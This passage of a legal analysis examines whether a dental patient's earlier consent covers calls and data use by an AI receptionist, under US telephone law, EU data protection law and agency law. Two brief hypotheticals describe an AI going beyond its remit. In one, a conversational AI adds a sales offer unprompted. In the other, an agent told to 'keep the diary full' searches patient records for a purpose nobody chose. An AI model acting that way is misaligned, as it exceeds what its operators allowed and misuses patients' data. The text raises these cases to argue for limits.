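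This would split variant (a) in two. The clinic could use its existing consents for an AI that only reads out the appointment time, but not for one that also offers other times and answers questions about parking, as an AI receptionist is meant to do. The distinction is sensible because confusion about who is speaking matters more when the patient has to respond. But much of Saunders and Carter's evidence concerns scammers with cloned voices, who would not ask for consent under any rule. An honest clinic might remove most of the confusion without a new form by announcing at the start of the call that the caller is an AI.

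Saunders and Carter also wanted every artificial or prerecorded call to include an automatic way to opt out. People had complained that some medical offices could not stop their own reminders, because outside contractors made the calls and the offices had no way to pass on patients' requests.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Shankaran, founder of the AI phone company CallSphere, calls the 2026 rule on disclosure "unsettled" and advises callers to disclose the AI anyway.

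### What giving out a number permits

Few people explicitly consent to artificial voices, so courts decide which calls a person permits by writing a phone number on a form. The Ninth Circuit, following the FCC, treats knowingly giving a business a number as prior express consent to some calls, but not all.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Van Patten v. Vertical Fitness Group* (2017), a man had given his number when he joined a gym. Years after he cancelled his membership, he received a text inviting him to return (the TCPA treats texts as calls). The court held that his consent covered the text because it was about gym membership, and that he had not clearly revoked that consent. But it also said that giving out a number does not show willingness to be called for just any reason. A year later, in *Fober v Mgmt and Tech Consultants LLC*, the same court said that a call must relate to the reason the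 person gave the number, a formulation that other courts now quote.

It is less clear how closely a call must relate to the reason the person gave their number. In *Jacksen v. Chapman Scottsdale Autoplex* (2023), a woman had given a car dealership her number for "servicing and collection contacts" about the car she was buying. Five years later she received marketing for a new car, and a federal court in Arizona found that this went beyond her consent.

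Both the gym member and the car buyer received advertising years later from a business they had dealt with. The difference seems to be what they had agreed to. The car buyer's consent stated a purpose, and selling her another car wasn't part of it. The gym member had simply given his number when he joined, and the message was about the same gym. The dental patient is more like the car buyer because she said what her number was for.

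### Consent that reaches a contractor

In *Phelps v. Signify Health* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona considered both what a call may be about and who may make it. Jon Phelps gave his number to the insurer Aetna when he enrolled in a health plan. Between August and December 2024, he received four recorded messages from Signify Health, which contacts patients on behalf of insurers. The company asked him to call back about "a valuable service" included in his membership.

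Phelps argued that he had refused such calls. Aetna's member website had a box to tick to accept calls with a prerecorded voice from Signify or other providers, and he had left it empty. He also regarded the calls as sales pitches, because Signify's pay depended on how many people signed up. The court ruled against him. It held that Signify's motives were irrelevant, that Phelps had consented to calls about his health plan by giving Aetna his number, and that these calls were about his plan.

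The court's answer about the box is weak. It reasoned that Phelps might have declined calls about additional resources, whereas these calls concerned his existing membership. That reasoning addresses only the subject of the calls, but the box also mentioned the kind of voice. Someone who declines recorded calls has expressed a preference about the method, whatever the calls are about.

Signify still had to show that consent given to Aetna extended to Signify. Under the FCC's interpretation, which the Ninth Circuit has adopted, a call by a company's agent counts as the company's own call. The court found that Signify was Aetna's agent, although the main contract between the two companies stated that it was not. The court relied on a more detailed schedule, which prevailed over the main contract in any conflict. The schedule required Signify to call Aetna's members, allowed it to use recorded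 messages and gave Aetna control over the work. The court rejected Signify's alternative argument that it didn't need to be Aetna's agent.

By the same reasoning, a patient's consent to calls from a clinic would extend to an AI company the clinic hired to make them, if the company called on the clinic's behalf and under its control. This would be true even if their contract described the company as an independent contractor.

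Consent given to one company doesn't extend to every company connected with it. According to TCPAWorld, the Ninth Circuit held in *Satterfield* (2009) that a disclosure mentioning a company's "affiliates" did not authorize calls from businesses that weren't its corporate siblings. The court also defined express consent as consent that is "clearly and unmistakably stated". If the clinic's AI supplier used the patient's number to sell her its own products, it could not rely on the consent she gave the clinic.

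### Three rulings that weakened the FCC's rules

Much of this law depends on the FCC's reading of "prior express consent". Since January 2025, courts have become much less willing to accept that reading.

That month, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down an FCC rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. The rule targeted websites that collect a shopper's number and pass it to many sellers. Shoppers would have had to consent to one seller at a time, and the calls would have had to relate to the website where they consented. The court held that the FCC could not require more than "prior express consent" ordinarily means.

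In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that a court hearing a TCPA lawsuit must interpret the act for itself and need not defer to the FCC. A business or a patient can now argue in an ordinary lawsuit that an FCC rule has no basis in the act.

The Fifth Circuit then rejected the written consent rule in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (Elrod, 2026). Radley Bradford had given a pest control company his mobile number in case it "needed to get in contact" with him. The company called him with recorded messages asking him to schedule a "renewal inspection". He scheduled inspections and renewed his plan four times, but later sued because he had never consented in writing. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* reports that he claimed $36,000 for himself and millions for other customers.

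Elrod began with the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined express consent as consent given directly, either by word of mouth or in writing. The act doesn't distinguish between marketing and other calls, so spoken consent is enough for both. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the renewal calls were marketing.

Bradford had apparently expected only appointment reminders. Elrod replied that Bradford hadn't limited his consent to reminders when he gave the number, and had never objected to the calls. The court gave no weight to his unstated expectation, and treated his silence much as the majority in *Jimeno* treated the driver's.

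This part of the opinion does not fit well with the dictionary definition Elrod quoted, which describes consent "requiring no inference or implication". The court had to infer that giving a number for contact meant consenting to recorded calls about renewal. Elrod also cited the four renewals as support. They show that Bradford valued the service, but a renewal that followed a call is weak evidence of what he had agreed to before the call.

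The ruling returned the law on consent to where it stood before October 2013, when the written consent rule took effect, according to Steptoe's *moving forward to the past* (2026). The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and CompliancePoint's *5th circuit rules written consent not required for prerecorded calls* advises businesses that call people nationwide to keep getting written consent. TCPAWorld reports that a federal trial court in Maryland has also rejected the written consent rule and that one in Delaware seems inclined to.

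The FCC also made it easier to get consent for informational calls by presuming it whenever someone gives a number for a closely related purpose. TCPAWorld expects courts to reject that presumption too, in which case a clinic would need something clearer than a number on a form, even for reminders. But in *Bradford*, the court rejected the argument that giving a number is only implied consent, saying that Bradford had raised it too late and that it was wrong anyway.

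The FCC's ruling on AI voices no longer binds courts either. According to TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a company could plausibly argue that an AI that composes its replies during the call isn't "prerecorded", but has almost no chance of arguing that something called artificial intelligence isn't "artificial". The name alone proves little, since an AI could play a recording of a real person. The FCC's reason, that no person is using the voice to speak, is better because such a voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit had also described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

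The FCC's proposal to require that consent forms mention AI is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Saunders and Carter argued in November 2024 that the FCC's broad power to make rules under the act lets it define consent, and so require that consent mention AI. Two months later, the Eleventh Circuit rejected a rule that added conditions to consent. A rule requiring people to agree specifically to AI calls would face the same objection, unless the FCC could show that consent that doesn't specify the kind of caller isn't express consent to calls from an AI.

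### Whether consent must mention the technology

No court appears to have decided whether consent must specify the technology a caller will use. In May 2026, TCPAWorld listed this as a question courts still had to answer, along with whether consent must identify the caller and the purpose of the call.

The wording of the act favours the clinic. It exempts a "call" made with the prior express consent of the person called, and mentions the artificial voice separately. Taken literally, this means the person called has to consent to the call but not to the voice. The results in *Phelps* and *Bradford* fit this reading. Both men received recorded calls after giving out a number for ordinary contact, and both courts found consent, although neither directly considered whether a person must consent to the technology specifically.

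The patient can reply that this leaves the consent requirement with little effect. The rule doesn't restrict calls that a person dials by hand, so the only consent that matters under it is consent to the kind of call it does restrict. If a general willingness to receive calls is enough, the act protects her only from businesses she never gave her number to. She could add that if nobody mentioned a machine, her consent to its calls was hardly "clearly and unmistakably stated", as *Satterfield* required.

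The patient's argument fits the purpose of the act better, but a court today would probably side with the clinic on a plain reminder because its argument fits the decided cases better. The patient has one point that Bradford lacked, because she said "reception" could call. That word would limit who may call unless a court read it as simply meaning the clinic.

### The petition to allow political calls without consent

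In 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI voices, in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Under the proposal, callers could call each person up to three times in 30 days and would have to stop within ten days of being asked, according to *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026).

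The Club for Growth argued that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech. It said the change would help groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also pointed out that such calls to landlines are already legal without consent. That makes the law inconsistent, but it doesn't settle which rule should change.

The FCC asked for public comments in September, and it could have ruled before the midterm elections on 3 November. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI talking to voters could make false promises about a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that voters might not know what an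 AI caller does with what they tell it.

Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, objected that a limit of three calls a month is meaningless when many campaigns and committees could each make that many. If twenty groups did, a voter could receive sixty calls in a month. EPIC also asked the FCC to reject the petition, arguing that unwanted calls to mobile phones are just as disruptive when they are political. The FCC does not appear to have decided.

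The petition would replace the voter's permission with limits on how often each group may call. Those limits would partly replace the cost of human callers as a check on the number of calls. But a voter who dislikes AI calls would have to object separately to each group, usually after it had already phoned her.

### The clinic's reminder and the clinic's sales call

The table shows how the TCPA's consent rule probably applies to the reminder in variant (a) and to a sales call about tooth whitening, assuming that she signed nothing and that no exemption applies.

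| Call | In Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi | In the rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, a person dials and speaks | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Marketing, a person dials and speaks | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Reminder, AI voice | Consent needed, and giving her number probably suffices | Consent needed, and giving her number probably suffices |
| Marketing, AI voice | Spoken consent would suffice, but hers probably doesn't cover marketing | FCC rule requires written consent, which she hasn't given |

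The top two rows cover only the rule about artificial voices and automatic dialling. Separate do-not-call rules may still restrict a person's sales calls.

The AI's reminder is probably lawful across the country because it concerns exactly what the patient gave her number for. The sales call is probably unlawful everywhere. Outside the Fifth Circuit, the lack of a signed agreement is enough to make it so, unless the court follows *Bradford*. Within the Fifth Circuit, the clinic no longer needs a signature, but it still needs consent that covers the call. The patient's consent probably doesn't, because she gave her number for appointments, whereas Bradford gave his for contact in general. *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound*, by Retell AI, which sells AI callers, similarly warns that a clinic that collects numbers for reminders needs separate consent to promote a new cosmetic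 service.

Some calls fall between the two. Suppose the AI rings to tell the patient she is overdue for a check-up and offers to book one. The call is about an appointment, but it also brings the clinic business, much like the calls about renewal inspections in *Bradford*. The trial court decided that those calls weren't marketing, and the Fifth Circuit left the point open. Outside the Fifth Circuit, the classification matters because it determines whether the clinic needs her signature.

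A reminder can also turn into a sales call partway through. The FCC requires written consent for any call that "includes or introduces an advertisement", so one sentence about teeth whitening at the end could trigger the requirement. A recording contains only what the clinic put in it, but a conversational AI might add the offer by itself, for example after a patient mentions that coffee has stained her teeth. A clinic that relies on consent to reminders therefore has to control what the AI may say after confirming the appointment.

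## Consent to one use of personal data when AI changes the use

Under US telephone law, the clinic needs consent because of the kind of voice the patient hears. Under EU data protection law, the voice hardly matters, and whether her consent carries over depends mostly on what the clinic uses her data for. If an AI does the receptionist's job with the same data and for the same purpose, the clinic therefore has a fairly strong argument that her consent still applies. That argument can fail once the clinic has the AI do something else.

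The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the *controller*, and an organisation that handles data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*. The clinic is the controller of the patient's file, and the company that supplies its AI receptionist is normally a processor.

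### Consent and purpose

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign that a person agrees to the use of her data. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove she gave it and allows her to withdraw it at any time. The patient's remark at the desk in 2023 might qualify if someone made a note of it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) say that a person's consent is informed only if she knows who the controller is, what each use of the data is for, which kinds of data it involves and that she can withdraw her consent. Where relevant, she must also know that software will make decisions about her.

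Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. A clinic can use a patient's data to manage appointments under its contract with her, for example. Health data need a further justification under Article 9, which allows professionals bound to secrecy to use them for care. So the clinic may never have relied on consent as the GDPR defines it, even though the patient plainly gave permission in the ordinary sense.

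Purpose limitation applies whichever legal ground the clinic relies on. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Hogan Lovells' *Compatibility test* observes that companies starting a project with old data usually focus on the legal ground and on what they must tell people, but they also need to check compatibility.

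### A new means to the same purpose

In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the question of compatibility arises only if the later purpose differs from the original one. The EDPB similarly says that consent can cover several operations as long as they serve the same purpose. When an AI phones the patient to confirm Tuesday's appointment, the clinic is using her number for the purpose she gave it for, so it doesn't need new consent merely because software makes the call.

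But this reasoning covers only the patient's phone number. A receptionist's call leaves little record except a tick in the diary, while an AI may record the patient's voice, produce a transcript and send both to a supplier. The recording and transcript are new data, and the clinic needs a legal ground for collecting them.

The EDPB also warns that consent stops being valid if the processing changes "considerably", but does not say how much change that is. A sensible reading is that a change counts if it alters something the patient needed to know when she agreed, such as who receives her data. New diary software would not count, but sending recordings of her voice to a company she has never heard of might.

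Even when the old permission still holds, the change can trigger other duties:

- **Notice.** Articles 13 and 14 require the clinic to tell patients who receives their data, so it may have to add the AI supplier to its privacy notice.
- **A contract with the supplier.** Article 28 requires one, and the supplier may use the data only on the clinic's instructions.
- **An impact assessment.** Under Article 35, the clinic must assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly when it uses new technology. Large-scale use of health data always requires an assessment. A single dentist's practice would probably fall below that threshold, but a chain would not.

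These duties require the clinic to tell the patient about the AI, and perhaps to study its effects on her, but not to ask her permission.

### When the software decides

Article 22 treats a machine differently from a person doing the same work for the same purpose. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that legislation authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, it requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

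Confirming an appointment does not significantly affect anyone. But if the clinic keeps one emergency slot a day and the AI uses what callers say about their pain to decide who gets it, someone with an abscess who has to wait until next week is significantly affected. Article 22 probably applies to the AI's decision, though it would not apply if a receptionist made the same choice. The patient's remark in 2023 can't be explicit consent to a kind of decision nobody had mentioned to her.

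The clinic's decisions may count as solely automated even if a receptionist confirms every booking, because of the Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation and said that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed her Article 22's protections, because the lender made the decision but the agency held the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

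By the same reasoning, if the receptionist almost always accepts the AI's ranking of callers, that ranking is probably the decision. This resembles the problem of the official who signs whatever the system produces, except that EU law considers both who has the authority and how much the human relies on the output.

The patient could then ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the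 information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. A clinic would find this duty hard to meet if its AI produced no reasons for ranking one toothache above another.

### How the compatibility test works

When the purpose does change, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider at least five factors:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
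2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
3. the nature of the data, and in particular whether they concern health or another specially protected subject;
4. the possible consequences for the person; and
5. safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The controller doesn't have to apply the test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if certain kinds of legislation permit it.

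*Digi* is the main example of how the test is applied. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints.

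The Court of Justice said that the factors in Article 6(4) reflect the need for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and for later uses to stay within customers' legitimate expectations. It saw such a link here because errors in the customer database could harm the service for which customers had given Digi their data. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy after the tests ended was a separate breach, because the GDPR also limits how long a controller may store data.

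### Data first collected on consent

Digi had collected its data under contracts with its customers. Commentators disagree about whether a controller can use the compatibility test if it first obtained the data by consent.

On a strict view, consent to one use of personal data does not cover a new use. The European Commission advises businesses that data collected on consent can't be used beyond what the consent covers without new consent or a new legal ground. The EDPB gives the example of a cable company that collects viewing habits, with consent, to recommend films. If the company later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising, it needs new consent. The UK, which has kept its own version of the GDPR, wrote a similar rule into law in 2025, with limited exceptions.

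The wording of Article 6(4) doesn't require this strict view. Its compatibility test doesn't apply when the person has consented to the *new* purpose, but the article doesn't exclude data collected by consent for the old one. Under the strict view, a company that asked permission would, oddly, be less free to reuse data than one that never asked. The best reply is that by asking, a company tells the person that the choice is hers, and she may have agreed only because the request was narrow. But the context factor can account for this without ruling out the test.

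Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, suggests that a compatible purpose needs no legal ground beyond the one that allowed the collection. But Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* argues that Article 6(4) is only a compatibility test, not a legal ground. The recital is hard to apply literally to consent, because if consent has to be specific to a purpose, the patient's agreement to reminders can't also be the legal ground for something else. The EDPB accordingly says that a controller with a new purpose needs additional consent unless another legal ground fits the situation better. The safest course for the clinic is to check both compatibility and the legal ground.

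### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which manages a London hospital, wanted an app that would alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. On 30 September 2015 it agreed that DeepMind, Google's AI company, would process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection* (2017). DeepMind used the records to test whether the app, called Streams, was clinically safe. Streams applied a formula that the NHS already used and did not rely on AI.

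The hospital had not asked the patients for their consent. Staff in British hospitals routinely share a patient's information with colleagues who are treating her, on the basis that coming for treatment implies consent. The argument for the trial was that Streams was also for "direct care", so the same implied consent covered it.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rejected the argument that the safety testing was direct care, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. A patient who had gone to the hospital's accident and emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a third party to have access to her data to test a new app. The hospital had not told patients enough about the trial. It had also failed to show that testing the app required as many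 as 1.6 million records.

Health Data Management's *Google's DeepMind violated UK law in use of patient data* reports that Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said the hospital should have been far more open with patients. The ICO required the hospital to sign an undertaking to change its practices, according to WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), but did not fine it. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, A&O Shearman doubts that the failures could have met the legal threshold for a fine, which required a likelihood of substantial damage or distress.

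The Royal Free sent health records to another company to test a new product, and most of the people in those records would never need a kidney alert. This is harder to defend than the testing in *Digi*, where the company was repairing a service its own customers already used. The Court of Justice accepted in that later case that testing can be close enough to the original purpose. The ruling gives some support to the argument that testing an app is a necessary part of care, since nobody should treat patients with an untested one. But implied consent also depends on what patients can be expected to know. A patient in 2015 could guess that a nurse would read her chart, but not that DeepMind would receive it.

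The ICO decided the case under the Data Protection Act 1998, which the GDPR has since replaced. The case is still relevant to replacing people with AI because the ICO's objections would have applied equally if DeepMind had hired people to test the app by hand.

### Scheduling, selling and training

The table applies the five factors to an AI that only schedules appointments and to variants (b) and (c) from the imaginary clinic. The test isn't strictly necessary for the scheduling AI, because its purpose hasn't changed, but that case is a useful comparison.

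| Factor | AI that only schedules | (b) Searching records for whitening customers | (c) Using call transcripts as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Same purpose | Weak, since the records exist for treatment | Weak for a supplier's product, closer for repairing the clinic's own system |
| Context | She gave her number for this | She confided in a dentist | She thought she was only talking to her clinic |
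| Nature of the data | Her number and appointment times | Health data | Her voice and what she said, often about her health |
| Consequences | At worst, a wrong booking | An unwanted and perhaps embarrassing offer | A model may retain some of her words |
| Possible safeguards | Access to the diary only | An opt-out, review by the dentist | Removing identifying details, deleting transcripts |

The whitening search probably fails the test, because the AI opens thousands of files to find buyers. The clinic's best argument is that a dentist could mention whitening at a check-up and nobody would think she had misused the file, but she has the file open to treat that patient. Using the AI to find patients with untreated decay and ask them to come in would be different, because that is part of their care.

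The search would fail just as clearly if the receptionist did it by hand. The sales call that follows raises a separate problem, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing calls made by automated systems without human intervention.

The result for training depends on what the training is for. If the AI keeps booking patients for the wrong day, and the clinic uses a few transcripts to correct the fault and then deletes them, the case resembles *Digi*. If the supplier uses the transcripts to improve a product it sells to other businesses, the link to the patient's appointment is remote. The supplier also becomes a controller for that processing under Article 28(10), because it has decided the purpose itself, and so needs its own legal ground. This rule is similar to the extension test that some California courts apply to AI suppliers.

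Dentists' duty of professional secrecy may rule out the training in any case. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), further processing should not take place if it conflicts with a legal or professional duty of secrecy.

In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, from December 2024, the EDPB accepted that developers can sometimes train models on personal data without consent, based on legitimate interests. The developer must identify a lawful and clearly stated interest, and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. That balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test and the special rules on health data, which are the main obstacles to variant (c).

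The opinion also affects the clinic as a customer. The EDPB does not treat a model trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. A business that uses another company's model should also check, to an appropriate extent, that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. So the clinic may need to find out whose phone calls trained the AI it is buying.

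The clinic could ask patients to consent to training. It would have to ask for this separately from consent to reminders, because otherwise it would be unclear what a patient had agreed to. It also shouldn't make treatment depend on the answer, since consent is hardly free if patients must give it to see a dentist.

### Whether a purpose can be worded to cover anything

The clinic might try to avoid the compatibility test by describing its original purpose more broadly. "Patient services and communications" could cover reminders, whitening offers and perhaps improvements to the AI. Because the controller writes the description, a sceptic could say that purpose limitation restricts only controllers whose lawyers draft the purpose too narrowly.

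The law requires a purpose to be specific. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, which the EDPB later replaced, gave "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" as examples of descriptions that are usually too vague. The EDPB says specific consent protects people against "function creep", the gradual widening of purposes after they have agreed to hand over their data. If the clinic relies on consent and its request was too vague for that consent to be valid, it hasn't gained permission for whitening offers and may also have lost its permission for reminders.

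This reply works against the crudest descriptions, but it doesn't establish how specific a description must be. Even with a fairly precise purpose such as "managing appointments", it is unclear whether the purpose covers an AI that predicts which patients will fail to turn up and double-books their slots. A purpose can also be too narrow. If it were "reminders from the front desk by telephone", moving the phone to another room might require a new assessment. Data law therefore shares the problem of descriptions that philosophers of consent face. Its main advantage is that regulators and courts also ask what people could reasonably expect, and a controller can't change those expectations just by rewriting its privacy notice.

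AI agents make the objection more pressing because people give them open-ended tasks. Suppose the clinic tells an agent to "keep the diary full". The agent might send reminders, offer cancelled slots to other patients and search the records for people who might want whitening. It would then be using the records for at least two purposes, only one of which the clinic knowingly chose. The access token that lets the agent open the records usually doesn't specify a purpose either.

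In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO warned that organisations may define their purposes for using personal data too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. It also expected agents to increase the number of automated decisions, and to use or infer sensitive information that nobody intended them to handle. The organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for complying with the law. The report anticipates likely problems and isn't formal guidance. Isabel Barberá examined similar risks for the EDPB in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), which includes an example of an AI assistant that manages someone's travel and diary.

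The clinic can reduce the risk by setting the agent's access separately for each task. An agent that fills cancelled slots needs the diary and the waiting list, but not notes about stained teeth.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should adopt its position in February. The existing GDPR applies until the changes take effect.

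The Council's text would add an Article 88bis that would let a controller rely on legitimate interests to process personal data while developing or operating an AI system. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already rely on this ground, though its use has been disputed, and that they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Those people would keep a right to object.

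The privacy group noyb reads the same article very differently. In *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation", and the group argues that companies could use decades of personal data almost without restriction as long as AI was involved. noyb is right that the promised safeguards largely repeat existing duties. But its claim that such processing would automatically be lawful is hard to reconcile with the balancing requirement that Cornelißen describes.

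Variant (c) would remain difficult even under the new article. A legal ground for training doesn't make the purpose compatible, and the exception for health data is narrow. Cornelißen explains that the exception covers only health data that end up in a training set incidentally, and that the company must delete them if it finds them. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also excluded from it health data that people provide to an AI system while it is in use. Patients provide such data when they describe their toothache to an AI receptionist.

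**Research.** The GDPR already treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The Commission proposed stating that researchers don't need to apply the five factors, and defining research more broadly. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that commercial AI development could then count as research. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the new definition. The June draft still exempted research from the five factors, but said research should follow a systematic method and ethical standards and add to society's general knowledge. A supplier that tunes its receptionist to book more appointments would struggle to meet these criteria, although the draft allows research to have commercial aims.

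Criticism has also come from the other side. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was cutting the binding text and lengthening the recitals, and that this would leave more interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 to say when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. In March, EDRi thought the Council of the EU had abandoned this change, but part of it returned in the Council's June draft. A controller can currently make a solely automated decision if that is necessary for a contract, and it can be argued that it is never necessary when a person could decide instead. Under the draft, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could make it, but a controller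 with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

Such a change would make it easier for many businesses to replace a human decision-maker with an AI without asking anyone's consent. It would probably not help the clinic with its emergency slot, because the AI would decide based on what callers said about their health, and the contract exception doesn't cover decisions that use health data.

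## When a permission expires or no longer fits

Under telephone law and data law, the answer depends mostly on what the patient agreed to in 2023. But even if her permission covered calls from an AI, it may have ended before the AI took over.

Agency law has detailed rules on how permissions end, because agents often act while the principal is elsewhere. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, at the time she acts, that the principal wishes her to do so. An instruction from 2023 must therefore still support that belief on the day she acts on it. Sections 3.06 to 3.10 set out what can end her authority.

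### Five ways a permission ends

The simplest permissions end on a stated date or when the task is complete. Section 3.09 covers both, since authority under it ends as the principal and the agent agreed. If they had not agreed on a period, the earlier *Restatement* of 1958 ended the authority after a reasonable time.

*Revocation* is the grantor's withdrawal of a permission. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, even after promising not to revoke it. The principal may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the agent's authority still ends. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's shares if he fails to repay.

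Authority also ends when either party dies or, if it is a company, ceases to exist (section 3.07). A principal's loss of mental capacity usually ends it too, unless a document such as a durable power of attorney preserves it (section 3.08). Revocation and the principal's death take effect only once the agent has notice of them. Notice covers facts the agent has reason to know as well as those the agent knows.

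Finally, a permission can end when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. This rule, in the second half of section 3.09, matters most when an AI takes over a task.

| What ends the permission | The patient's permission to call | The receptionist's login at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| A stated date | She said the clinic could ring until the end of June | The pharmacy issued the login for one year |
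| Completion | The appointment she was waiting for has taken place | The one order she needed to place has gone through |
| Revocation | She tells the clinic to stop | The pharmacy closes the account |
| Death or end of a party | She dies, or the clinic closes down | The receptionist leaves the clinic |
| Changed circumstances | She emigrates | The clinic moves its orders to another pharmacy |

These sections govern only delegation, and the patient never made the clinic her agent. But her consent can end in the same ways. Courts dealing with unwanted phone calls have drawn on both contract law and personal injury law to decide when consent ends.

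### What the principal would now want

Suppose a landowner tells an agent to sell a field for $50,000 and then goes hiking for a month. While he is away, the agent learns that the government will build a railway station next to the field, which makes it worth ten times as much. The owner hasn't revoked her authority to sell at $50,000, but under section 3.09 it has ended, because she should reasonably conclude that he would no longer agree to the sale.

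The test is what this principal would want, given what the agent knows of him, even if the agent thinks another choice would be wiser. The test is also objective, so an agent who carries on because she failed to draw the obvious conclusion has no authority, even if she is honest.

There is a good reason to let a hypothetical no end a permission, even though a hypothetical yes can't create one. An agent who stops unnecessarily can usually ask and start again, but one who wrongly carries on may have already sold the field.

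In the railway case the change comes from outside. When a clinic replaces its receptionist with an AI, the clinic both holds the permission and makes the change, and it knows the date in advance. It could ask patients before switching the system on, so it has much less excuse for guessing than the landowner's agent does.

The test settles only clear cases. Some patients would mind a reminder from an AI and others wouldn't, so if the clinic has no evidence about this patient's view, it has no reason to conclude that she has changed her mind. The clinic can use the test to decide that a permission has ended, but it has to work out what the permission originally covered in some other way.

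### Withdrawing consent to calls

Revoking a permission should be simpler, since the person who gave it says herself that she is withdrawing it. It became complicated in US telephone law because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not mention revocation.

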